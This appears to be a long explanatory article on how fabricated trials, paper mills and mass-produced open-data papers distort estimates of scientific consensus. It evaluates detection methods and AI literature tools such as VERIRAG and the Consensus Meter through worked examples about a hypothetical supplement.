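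Other patterns are harder to explain innocently. One trial that Carlisle classed as a zombie without seeing its records reported 32 rates, such as 26 of 100 patients, and the numerator was even in all of them. If odd and even numerators were equally likely and independent, this would happen in about one in four billion trials. Duplicating every patient's row in the data would make all the numerators even.

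Carlisle is best known for a check on baseline data, the patients' characteristics before treatment. Random allocation should leave the groups differing only by chance, so groups that are far too similar or too different suggest a problem. According to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*, his 2012 analysis of one researcher's trials led to an investigation and 172 retractions. The check works well on many trials by one author but is a weak test of a single trial. Of the 73 submissions with false data, 61 had baseline p-values above 0.01, the threshold below which one leading medical journal starts an investigation.

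None of these checks proves fraud. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that only an investigation can establish why a paper's numbers are wrong, but that readers mainly need to know whether the paper is reliable. The same is true when estimating consensus, because an impossible average is no better as evidence if it came from carelessness rather than fraud. Ordinary software should do the arithmetic, because language models can detect impossible statistics and still rely on them.

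### How a few trials changed the ivermectin estimates

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies, giving more weight to more precise ones, which usually means larger ones. One fabricated trial can therefore outweigh several honest trials. Suppose nine trials with 100 patients each find on average that a supplement has no effect on blood pressure, and a fabricated trial with 600 patients reports an 8-point fall. Weighting by number of patients gives a combined fall of 600 × 8 / 1,500 = 3.2 points.

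Astral Codex Ten's *Ivermectin* describes a trial by Elgazzar and others that reported a benefit from treating COVID-19 with ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. People who wanted to check the trial obtained its raw data. Some patients appeared to have died before the trial began, and the records of others came in groups of four that looked copied and pasted. Removing this trial from meta-analyses eliminated much of the drug's apparent benefit.

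In *The lesson of ivermectin* (2021), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, Jack Lawrence, Kyle Sheldrick and colleagues argued that meta-analyses based only on published summaries are inherently unreliable. According to Medical Xpress (2021), they want meta-analyses to exclude any study whose individual patient data aren't shared. *Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence* (2022), a reply in the same journal, argued against dismissing such analyses yet.

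A compromise is to keep the summaries but group trials by the quality of their data. Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022) did this in *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, checking raw data where they could. They had only four prevention trials, and rated one as potentially fraudulent and two as having a high risk of bias, which left very little to analyse. They found no significant effect on confirmed infections.

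Summary data can still give a reliable estimate when there are enough sound trials. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection* combined 40 trials and found no significant effect on mortality. The result was similar after excluding trials with a high risk of bias (relative risk of death 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.18). But decisions about a new drug usually come when there are only a few trials, and one bad trial distorts the combined result most when there are few others.

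Trials can also give misleading positive results without fabrication. *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19* left out trials suspected of fraud and found that the drug's apparent effect on mortality varied with how common the parasitic disease strongyloidiasis was locally. Ivermectin kills the parasite, so an honest trial could find a real benefit that had nothing to do with COVID-19. Checking the patient records for copied rows wouldn't reveal this.

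### Checklists for people reviewing trials

Reviewers often can't get patient records, so several groups have written checklists for judging a trial from its report. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* introduced TRACT, which includes questions about the trial's governance, dropout rates and baseline data. INSPECT-SR is a similar tool for use in systematic reviews.

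Such judgments can change a review's conclusions. According to *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, Alfirevic and colleagues, from a Cochrane group that reviews research on pregnancy, applied the group's screening tool to 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews. They concluded that 95 trials (25%) merited exclusion. Excluding them changed 14 of the reviews, and in six the conclusions or their implications differed in important ways. The team behind a guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome excluded 45% of eligible trials for similar reasons.

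These figures show that screening matters, but not that every excluded trial was false. An old trial can fail because its report gives too little information, while a fabricated one with a tidy registration and plausible dropout may well pass, as the bias tool's ratings of Carlisle's zombies suggest. People also tend to drop the qualifications when they repeat these estimates. The TRACT paper describes 26% of submissions to *Anaesthesia* as entirely fabricated, but 26% was the share of zombies among trials with patient records, and Carlisle also counted trials ruined by incompetence as zombies.

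### A methods checklist inside a retrieval system

Mohole, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIRAG*, automated this kind of audit for retrieval-augmented generation. Their system has a language model apply 11 checks to each retrieved paper, such as whether participant numbers are consistent, whether the authors justified the sample size and whether they dealt with missing data. A paper then contributes

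contribution = share of applicable checks passed × (1 − similarity to earlier papers)

The system totals the contributions for a claim and those against it separately. If no paper is neutral, the score is the supporting total divided by the sum of both totals, ignoring a small smoothing constant. The system accepts the claim if the score passes a threshold, which is higher for claims that need stronger evidence.

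The team tested it on 100 claims from retracted papers, using labels that two healthcare experts agreed on. They measured performance with macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms separately for valid and invalid claims, then averages the two scores.

| Papers the system could use | Best of four rival methods | VERIRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Only the retracted papers | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Retracted papers and papers refuting them | 0.42 | 0.57 |
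| The same, plus later research | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Refuting papers and later research only | 0.53 | 0.65 |

VERIRAG outscored its rivals in all four rows, but only about five of the 100 test claims were valid. A program that called every claim invalid would score 0.49, which matches or beats the best rival in three of the four rows. Much of VERIRAG's advantage may come from requiring stronger evidence before accepting a claim. When the team removed VERIRAG's adjustable threshold, its score in the third row fell from 0.59 to 0.22.

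The checks have had little validation. Mohole and colleagues had two other language models assess half of the data and measured how often those two agreed. Their agreement was reasonable (a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but two models can make the same mistake. No human expert assessed whether the checks gave the right answers.

The checks also mostly cover what a paper reports. VERIRAG rejected a claim from a retracted study of rat lungs because the paper had no power analysis and did not address missing data or outliers. Many honest papers omit these, and a paper mill can add a sentence on each. Suppose the mill's forty supplement papers pass 90% of the checks and the twenty honest papers pass 70%. Without the similarity penalty, the supplement's score would be 87%, slightly worse than counting papers. If the system recognised the mill's papers as near-copies and cut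 their weight by 90%, the score would fall to 64%. That drop would come from the penalty, which relies on shared wording that a mill can change.

### Real data in formulaic papers

A paper can use data with a fully documented source and still provide almost no evidence for its claim. NHANES is a large US health survey whose data anyone can download. The 2021–2023 edition has over 700 variables. If somebody tests 700 variables that are unrelated to depression for an association with it, about 35 will be significant at the 5% level by chance, and each could become a paper. An auditor who reran the analysis would get exactly the published result.

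In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 NHANES papers that link a single factor to a health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The main author's affiliation was in China for 2 of the 25 papers up to 2020 and for 292 of the 316 after that.

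The team looked at depression more closely, since 28 of the papers each reported a significant link between it and some factor. They treated these as 28 tests of one dataset and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false findings. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with

0.05 × k / (28 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/28))

The 13th smallest p-value was 0.002, below its limit of 0.0059. The next two were both 0.008, just over their limits, and the remaining 13 were between 0.02 and 0.044. So only 13 of the 28 findings passed the correction. The correction is strict, and a finding that fails it may still be true. But it accounts only for published tests, and authors may have run many more.

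Suchak and colleagues also found signs that authors chose their data selectively. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, only four used all the available years. Two examined the index's link with diabetes, one using 2003–2018 and the other 2017–2020, although data existed for 1999–2020. The team doesn't accuse any particular paper of coming from a mill. But real data from a respected survey would appeal to a mill because they give a paper what *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* calls "instant credibility".

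The problem extends well beyond one survey. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, counted papers using 36 health datasets and flagged nine for which the 2025 count was well above the trend from 2014 to 2022. The number of papers using these nine rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast. Titles also became more alike. Among papers using one US database of mortality and other health statistics, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69%.

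The excess of 11,577 papers may include worthwhile ones, because a dataset can become popular after it improves, and AI tools also help honest researchers write faster. Still, the number of papers mentioning genomics, which the team used as a comparison, grew by only 40% over the same three years, while the number using the nine datasets tripled.

In response, some journals now automatically reject certain kinds of open-data papers, and others ask authors to explain their choices. *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* argues that these explanations are unlikely to help much, since AI can write them too. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, call the problem circular because open data help readers detect fraud but also supply the material for mass-produced papers.

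### Auditing the sixty papers

Suppose all twenty honest papers on the supplement have data that an auditor can verify, and none of the mill's papers do.

| What the reader keeps | Positive share |
|---|---|
| Every paper | 85% (51 of 60) |
| Papers with verifiable data | 55% (11 of 20) |
| Papers with verifiable data, counting the shared survey once | 31% (4 of 13) |
| As above, but four null trials can't release their records | 44% (4 of 9) |
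| All 13 studies, plus ten mill papers with synthetic data that pass | 61% (14 of 23) |

A data audit keeps the eight survey analyses, as a perfect text screen would, because their data are real. But a record of where the data came from also shows that all eight used the same survey.

Grouping papers by dataset also limits what a mill can gain by switching to public data. If it had written its forty papers from the same survey, all of them would pass the audit and support would return to 85%, but counting the survey once would still give 31%. The mill would gain more by spreading its papers over several datasets. If it used nine others, the reader would count 13 positive studies out of 22, or 59%. Even counting each dataset once gives it too much weight when authors search for positive results, since they probably didn't publish the analyses that found nothing.

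Carlisle suggests a softer approach, in which reviewers model how a treatment's estimated effect changes when they remove a third of the studies. Removing supplement papers at random would leave support at 85% on average, so the method helps only if reviewers are more likely to remove papers with signs of false data, as Carlisle also proposes.

### Honest studies that can't be checked

Excluding every study without patient records would lose a lot of honest work. The usual objection to sharing records is privacy, and Lawrence and colleagues answer that researchers can deal with it by planning early and anonymising the records. That is reasonable for new trials, but it doesn't help with a trial from the 1980s whose patients never agreed to sharing and whose records may no longer exist. If older trials of the supplement mostly found no effect, excluding them would make it look more effective.

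Confidentiality can also hide a problem. Carlisle mentions two COVID-19 papers that journals retracted because only one author could see the confidential patient data behind them. A refusal to share is therefore some evidence against a study, but how much depends on who asked and when. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that when *Anaesthesia* requested patient data for 68 trials under review, authors supplied them for 59 (87%), though most manuscripts had said nothing about sharing. For six trials, authors then reported errors in their own manuscripts before anyone had pointed them out. Authors have much less reason to cooperate with a stranger years after publication, so a literature-wide audit would probably get data for a much smaller share of trials.

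Preparing data takes time and skill, which poorer teams may lack. Only 24 of the 68 trials in Bramley's study clearly came with statistical code, even though code raises fewer privacy concerns than data, and several groups sent files that weren't code. Auditing is also slow. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on one spreadsheet. An auditor who saves time by checking only certain countries will find problems mainly in those countries.

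### Synthetic records, registration and signatures

Carlisle's methods work because people who invent data tend to be lazy. They copy rows, repeat sequences and forget that another spreadsheet contains the same patients. Software that draws each patient from a realistic statistical model would avoid these mistakes. An auditor could still ask for consent forms or call the hospital, but a spreadsheet alone would no longer be strong evidence that a trial took place. If every mill paper on the supplement came with such data, support would be 83% even with the survey counted only once.

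Researchers register a trial by publishing its plan, ideally before they recruit patients. Registration helps readers see whether the authors changed their main outcome after looking at the results. It was a poor sign that a trial was genuine in the study by Bramley and colleagues, where 94% of the trials that warranted retraction were registered, compared with 93% of the rest. A detailed plan might be more informative, but only 11 of the 209 trials had a registered analysis that matched the manuscript. None of the 11 was among the worst trials, though with so few that could easily be chance.

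For public datasets, Suchak and colleagues propose that each user apply for access and that papers cite an auditable account number. Readers could then see what an applicant had asked to study and group papers by account. This may not reduce the number of papers by itself, because five of the nine datasets that Spick and colleagues flagged, including UK Biobank, already require an application, credentials or a licence, although two of the five release some genetic results openly.

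Signed data records would address invented trials more directly. A hospital's system could compute a hash of each day's measurements, sign it with a secret key and publish the signature with the date. Anyone holding the data could later confirm that the hospital recorded those values on that day and that they hadn't changed since. To fake a three-year trial, a paper mill would then need signatures published throughout those three years.

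A signature would show who recorded the numbers and when, but not that they came from a patient. Someone at the hospital could enter invented readings every day and sign them. This would need a willing insider and take as long as a real trial, so requiring signatures would come closer to Douceur's resource tests than anything journals now ask for. Paper mills have paid journal editors up to $20,000, so some could presumably recruit such an insider. But every file would be signed with the hospital's key, so a reader could group the papers by hospital even if they shared no authors.

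## Systems that combine several signals, and how they treat dissent

A hospital's signature on a paper's data could be used to check that the data exist, and grouping papers by the hospital that signed could reveal which ones share data. Existing tools mostly combine weaker signals, such as citations and journal reputation, and do little to detect shared data.

### The Consensus Meter

Consensus is a commercial search engine for academic papers. For many yes-or-no questions, it displays the Consensus Meter, a coloured bar showing how many papers fall under "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". To choose those papers, the software finds about 1,500 candidates, reranks them by relevance and "research strength" (citation counts, recency and journal reputation), and keeps the top 20 in its Pro mode, according to *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* (Tay, 2025). The journal ratings come from SciScore,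 a company that scores papers on whether they report precautions such as blinding and randomisation. SciScore (2022) announced that Consensus would highlight papers from journals with high scores.

These signals help determine which papers are counted. Every counted paper has equal weight, so a study of 50 people counts as much as a study of 5,000. Tay calls this vote counting, a method that specialists in systematic reviews largely abandoned decades ago.

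The details behind the bar can be more useful than the totals it shows. When SMU Libraries asked whether chess training improves children's academic performance, the meter classified seven papers as "yes", two as "possibly", four as "mixed" and four as "no". Tay noticed that none of the seven "yes" papers was a randomised trial, systematic review or meta-analysis, while the more negative papers tended to be. That is a good reason to doubt the "yes" papers if all the studies are real, but study design is a less reliable guide when some are fabricated, because a paper mill can just as easily call an invented study a randomised trial.

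McGill University's science communication office tested Consensus in September 2025, mostly in its free mode, which summarises up to ten papers. The office's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?* reports that the tool handled non-existent papers well. When asked to summarise two fake references from a US government report, it said it couldn't find them. But the company's promise that "every paper we cite is guaranteed to be real" means only that the papers exist, as do all forty mill papers on the supplement.

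The meter did worse. For the question of whether ivermectin can treat cancer, it leaned towards yes, while the text beside it said that evidence in humans was insufficient. The answers also depended on wording. Asking about the "benefits" of cupping produced a favourable answer, while asking about the "scientific consensus" on it produced a sceptical one that cited different papers. No weighting scheme can correct for papers that the search didn't return. When the tester asked three times about taking acetaminophen during pregnancy, only one answer mentioned that the mother's illness might explain the apparent risk.

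Consensus removes duplicate records in its longest search mode. Neither review describes a correction for papers that share authors or data, and neither tested the tool on fabricated studies.

### Prototypes and proposals

*Plato's Cave*, by Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues, describes a system for assessing trust within a single paper. A language model splits the paper into up to 16 passages, such as hypotheses, methods and results, and maps which passages depend on others. AI agents then search the web and score each passage on six measures: source credibility, relevance, strength of evidence, rigour, reproducibility and citation support. A low score for one passage lowers trust in the passages that depend on it.

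The team tested the system on 104 papers already rated good, neutral or bad. It ranked a good paper above a bad one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The team tuned the weights on the same 104 papers, so performance on new papers would probably be lower. They didn't compare the system with anything simpler, such as journal rank. Processing a typical paper took 65 minutes and cost about 15 cents. The system might score a well-argued fabrication highly, since a sound argument can rest on invented numbers.

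Other projects try to measure agreement across papers. A 2026 preprint, *Quantifying Scientific Consensus in Biomedical Hypotheses via LLM-Assisted Literature Screening*, describes a system in which a language model reads each paper separately and labels it as supporting or contradicting a hypothesis. The system was accurate on BioNLI, a benchmark for this task, and combining several models made it more stable. Better labels make the count more accurate, but it is still a count of papers on each side, so even perfect labels for the sixty supplement papers would give 85%.

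In *Reading Between the Citations*, Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran (2026) use a language model to record what one paper says about another. The model reads every paragraph in which the first paper discusses the second, then labels the relation as critique, adoption, benchmark or neutral, and the attitude as positive or negative. The team built a network of 8,260 such claims from 127 papers on computer vision, and the labels agreed well with human judgments in a check of 150 cases. Unlike an ordinary search for similar passages, the network can list every critique of a paper, but it can't recover criticism that nobody cited, which was the main problem in Greenberg's muscle-disease network. The team also expanded its collection with the most-cited papers around ten starting points, so it may have left out critical papers that were rarely cited.

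Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, filtered more heavily, starting with about 180,000 papers on superconductivity and keeping the most-cited tenth from each year. A language model then scored how far each paper supported nine competing explanations of superconductivity. In a test on 50 papers, rewording the instructions made little difference, while switching to another model made the most difference. The team warns that an explanation with few papers isn't necessarily wrong. They also analyse each family of materials separately, because the most studied family would otherwise dominate the totals.

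*From Evidence to Knowledge* (2025) treats each article as a noisy, partial observation of an underlying structure. Language-model agents extract relationships between biomedical entities from thousands of papers, and a statistical model groups them into nested clusters. *From Evidence to Knowledge* criticises earlier methods for assuming that relationships are independent. This criticism concerns dependence between facts, such as how one gene relates to another, and dependence between papers from the same producer is a separate problem. The model found stable clusters despite unreliable inputs, which is encouraging if the errors are random, but forty coordinated papers would also produce a stable signal.

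In a 2025 comment in *Nature*, *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?*, Reynolds and colleagues proposed a broader system, a network of "living evidence databases" that continually gather and screen studies. According to the University of Cambridge announcement, the network would automatically remove compromised studies and recalculate the results. This would fix a real problem, because most systematic reviews that cite retracted papers remain uncorrected a year after somebody notifies their authors. A co-author's post, *Is AI poisoning the scientific literature?*, adds that humans should stay involved and that many separate databases are safer than a single one that somebody could erase. The proposal still depends on finding the compromised studies, and removing only retracted papers would barely change the estimate for the supplement.

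| System | Signals | Handling of dependence between papers | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Relevance, citations, recency, journal reputation | Removes duplicate records | Reviewers' own questions |
| Plato's Cave | Six scores for each passage | None, since it scores one paper at a time | 104 rated papers |
| Biomedical screening preprint | Support or contradiction | Judges each paper separately | BioNLI and well-established hypotheses |
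| Claim network | Stance and attitude of citations | Merges one paper's repeated mentions of another | 127 computer-vision papers |
| Superconductivity study | Citations, type of evidence, scored support | Analyses material families separately | Stability on 50 papers |
| Hierarchical model | Relationships extracted from papers | Models links between facts | Biomedical papers and cancer benchmarks |
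| Living databases | Screening and retractions | Recalculates after removals | Nothing yet, as a proposal |

None of these projects lists resistance to fabricated papers among its main results. The closest test is VERIRAG's, on claims from retracted papers.

### The sixty papers under every scheme

A good scheme should bring the estimate close to the 25% found among the honest trials. The table gives each scheme's result in a favourable case and after a typical failure.

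| Scheme | Favourable case | After the failure | The failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting papers | 85% | Not tried | |
| Text screen | 65% | 86% | The screen doesn't recognise the mill's template |
| Trust flow along citations | 61% | 82% | Trust doesn't reach six null papers |
| One vote per author group | 65% | 89% | Nobody knows that forty teams bought from one mill |
| Highly ranked journals only | 81% | 93% | Those journals prefer striking results |
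| Weighting by citations received | 94% | Not tried | |
| Removing dense citation clusters | 70% | 91% | The mill spreads its citations |
| Adjusting the count for retests | 73% | 83% | The rule changes only the two retested papers' weights |
| Counting only retests | 0% | 60% | Somebody forges three positive retests |
| Verifiable data | 55% | 85% | The mill supplies convincing synthetic records |
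| Verifiable data, with the survey counted once | 31% | 83% | The same |
| Detecting shared production and shared data | 36% | 74% | The reader links only half of the mill's papers |

The example in this table was constructed to expose the schemes' errors, so the table doesn't rank them in general. In the example, one paper mill produced two-thirds of the papers, and it places its work in good journals about as often as honest authors do. If the problem were instead one honest laboratory publishing the same result ten times, grouping papers by author would solve it and screening for fabrication would not help.

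Within the example, detecting shared production and shared data does most of the work, and each corrects an error that the other leaves behind:

| What the reader detects | Positive share |
|---|---|
| Neither | 85% (51 of 60) |
| Only that eight papers share a survey | 83% (44 of 53) |
| Only that forty papers share a producer | 57% (12 of 21) |
| Both | 36% (5 of 14) |
| Both, with papers in highly ranked journals counted twice | 35% |

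Finding the shared survey has little effect while the mill's papers outweigh all the others. Once the mill's papers count as one study, finding the survey removes another 21 points. Journal rank adds one point at the end.

How a reader combines two signals can matter as much as which signals they are. Suppose four null trials can't release their records, and four other null trials belong to the citation cluster of honest specialists. A reader who removes every paper with either warning sign removes all the mill's papers, but also eight of the nine null trials. Counting the survey once, 4 of the 5 remaining studies are positive, or 80%. A reader who removes only papers with both warning signs keeps every honest paper and ten of the mill's, and 61% of the remaining studies are positive. If the reader then counts those ten as one study because they share a producer, the estimate falls to 36%.

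### Why multiplying weights favours established groups

A simple way to combine signals is to give a paper a factor for each signal and multiply the factors. This is correct only if the signals are independent among genuine papers and among fabricated ones. Journal rank, citation count and university prestige are not independent, because well-known groups find it easier to publish in leading journals, and papers there attract more citations.

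Suppose each of these three signals alone doubles the odds that a paper is genuine. Multiplying the three factors raises the odds eightfold. If all three signals measure the same thing, the right factor is two. If their correlation is 0.6, the formula for the effective number of studies gives about 1.4 independent signals, and the right factor is roughly 2.6. Multiplying the factors of correlated signals is the same mistake as counting dependent papers as independent.

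The mistake harms newcomers the most. A sound trial from a provincial hospital may lack all three signals simply because few people have heard of the hospital, and multiplying the signals penalises it three times. A better method estimates the weights jointly from papers already known to be genuine or fabricated, so that a redundant signal gets little extra weight. In the finance study described earlier, this removed most of the gap between journals. However, the method needs examples of fabricated papers, and it can use only those that have been detected.

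### What a forger does with a published rule

A forger who knows the rule can buy the signals that add the most weight per dollar. Author slots cost a few hundred dollars, citations are sold in batches of fifty, and a language model can imitate careful prose for almost nothing. An outside laboratory's retest and three years of signed hospital records are much harder to buy. A rule that adds up many cheap signals may therefore look thorough but still be easy to beat.

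A campaign would adapt to the weights immediately, but paper mills may not at first. They would start if universities or funders used the weights to judge researchers, because customers would then pay for papers that score well.

Keeping the rule secret, as with the cancer screen, slows this down. But an author whose honest paper is given less weight can't find out why or correct the mistake. Tay makes a similar complaint about Consensus, whose users can't see why a paper ranked just below the cutoff of fifty.

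Random audits can keep forgers uncertain even when the rule is published. If an auditor examines one paper in ten, chosen at random, the chance that all forty of the mill's papers go unexamined is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. Catching one does little good unless the auditor can connect it to the other 39, so random audits also depend on detecting shared production.

### When agreement becomes its own evidence

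All these schemes have to do something with a paper that disagrees with the rest. Datta (2026), in *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction*, gives an unusually explicit rule. The pipeline uses a language model and other software to collect measurements of how strongly crystals respond to an electric field, then weights each measurement by its agreement with other papers. If at least three papers report the same quantity, a value that agrees with the group gets

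weight = min(1, 0.5 + 0.1 × number of reports) × share of reports that agree

A value that conflicts with the group gets 0.15. If only one or two papers report the quantity, each value gets 0.5.

Suppose a laboratory correctly measures a coefficient of 30, and other papers then report 20:

| Reports so far | Weight of the correct value | Weight of each wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 | |
| 30, 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
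| 30, 20, 20 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| 30, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Two wrong papers are enough to cut the correct value's weight by 70%, although nobody has found anything wrong with the measurement behind it. The pipeline guards against some copying by removing identical files and setting aside values that a paper quotes from earlier work. It doesn't check whether the agreeing papers share authors, samples or instruments.

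The effect can compound when a prediction model is trained on the weighted values, because the majority influences it most. The pipeline compares each value with a prediction from a model trained without it, and lists the values that don't fit. A dissenting value can fail this check because the model was trained on the papers that had already outvoted it. This second failure looks like new evidence against the value, but much of it comes from the same agreement among those papers.

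Datta uses the low weight mainly to catch misread values. About half of the values that the pipeline accepts differ from a hand-checked reference in at least one detail. One crystal's coefficient was recorded as 110 because the software had picked up the label for the direction of a cut. The pipeline also keeps conflicting values and lists them for review, because a rare value may be a correct measurement under unusual conditions. This seems a sensible compromise for a database full of reading errors, but the same rule applied to scientific claims would give low weight to correct claims that few papers yet support.

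The pipeline's physical checks are a better model for handling disagreement. The software extracted four coefficients for indium phosphide that the crystal's symmetry rules out, and the pipeline rejected them, as it would have even if ten papers had reported them. Medicine has few laws that strict, so checking a claim about a supplement usually requires new data.

### Stomach ulcers in 1984

In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed ulcers on stomach acid and stress. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall examined biopsies from 100 patients and found curved bacteria in almost all those with ulcers. They published the result in the *Lancet* in 1984 and suggested that the bacteria might be a cause. Later trials showed that antibiotics kept most ulcers from returning, and the two won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

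Nobody ran these weighting schemes in 1984, but their likely verdicts are fairly easy to work out:

| Scheme | Likely verdict in 1984 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting all papers on the causes of ulcers | Strongly against | Most papers were about acid |
| Text screen | No objection | The paper described a real study |
| Author groups | One vote in favour | One team had made the claim |
| Journal and author record | Mixed | The *Lancet* was prestigious, but Marshall was still in training |
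| Citations and trust flow | Little or no weight | Hardly anyone had had time to cite the paper |
| Retests | No verdict | Nobody had yet run the decisive trials |
| Data audit | Sound data, cause unproven | The biopsies existed but couldn't show which came first |
| Materials pipeline's weights | 0.5 or 0.15 | It depends on whether the acid papers count as conflicting reports |

"No verdict" was a reasonable answer at the time. Finding bacteria in ulcer patients doesn't prove that they cause ulcers, since damaged tissue might simply be easier to infect. But reporting that the literature rejected the idea would have been a serious mistake, because most of the acid papers had never tested it. Drugs that reduced acid healed ulcers, but they could do so whether or not bacteria had caused the damage, so their success had a likelihood ratio close to 1 on that question, however many papers reported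 it.

A scheme can avoid this mistake by counting only papers that tested the claim and reporting when there are few of them. Its estimate would then have changed as the antibiotic trials came in. Retests would have changed the estimate most, because outside teams could give patients antibiotics and see whether the ulcers returned.

Marshall and Warren, who were right that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, are a biased test of how a system should treat dissent, because people remember the dissenters who turned out to be right. Giving every lone claim extra weight would have helped Marshall and Warren, but also a great many claims that failed. It would also help paper mills, which often write about questions nobody else has studied. Leaving an untested claim marked "unknown" is safer than promoting or rejecting it.

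### What an answer could report

A single percentage can't distinguish a claim that many people rejected from one that few people tested. *Large Knowledge Model* (2026) describes a system that sorts evidence into supporting, opposing, conditional, insufficient and methodologically divergent items, each linked to its source. An answer could add the effective number of studies, the independent groups on each side, the retests, and how much the result depends on the weighting. For the supplement, counting the survey as one study, it would contain these figures:

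| What the answer reports | Mill undetected | Mill detected |
|---|---|---|
| Papers for and against | 51 and 9 | 51 and 9 |
| Effective number of studies | 53 | 14 |
| Groups that report their own trials, for and against | 42 and 6 | 2 and 6 |
| Retests that found an effect, and that did not | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Range of estimates under different weightings | 81% to 94% | 31% to 40% |

The first range covers plain counting, author groups, journal rank and citations. It is fairly narrow but misleading, because all four rules treat the mill's papers as separate studies. Agreement between weighting rules is reassuring only if the rules could fail for different reasons. In that column, only the retests indicate a problem. An answer should therefore also include what was checked, such as whether anyone looked for a common producer.

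Another easy addition would be to repeat the search and tell the reader if the caveats differ between runs. When McGill OSS asked the same question about acetaminophen three times, the answers came with different caveats.

There is still a good case for giving one clear verdict. A patient deciding whether to buy the supplement needs to know if it works, and is the person least equipped to judge that from five rows of figures. Readers may also pick the row they like. In the McGill comparison, ChatGPT presented homeopathy as a dispute in which the user could side with either the homeopaths or the scientific consensus. People who campaign to make a settled question look open want that kind of balance.

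An answer can give the verdict first, then the figures so readers can check it. If both retests of the supplement were large and planned in advance, the odds against the supplement working are about 380 to 1, and the verdict should be that it almost certainly doesn't work. If the retests were small and nobody has looked for a paper mill, the verdict should be that the question is unresolved.
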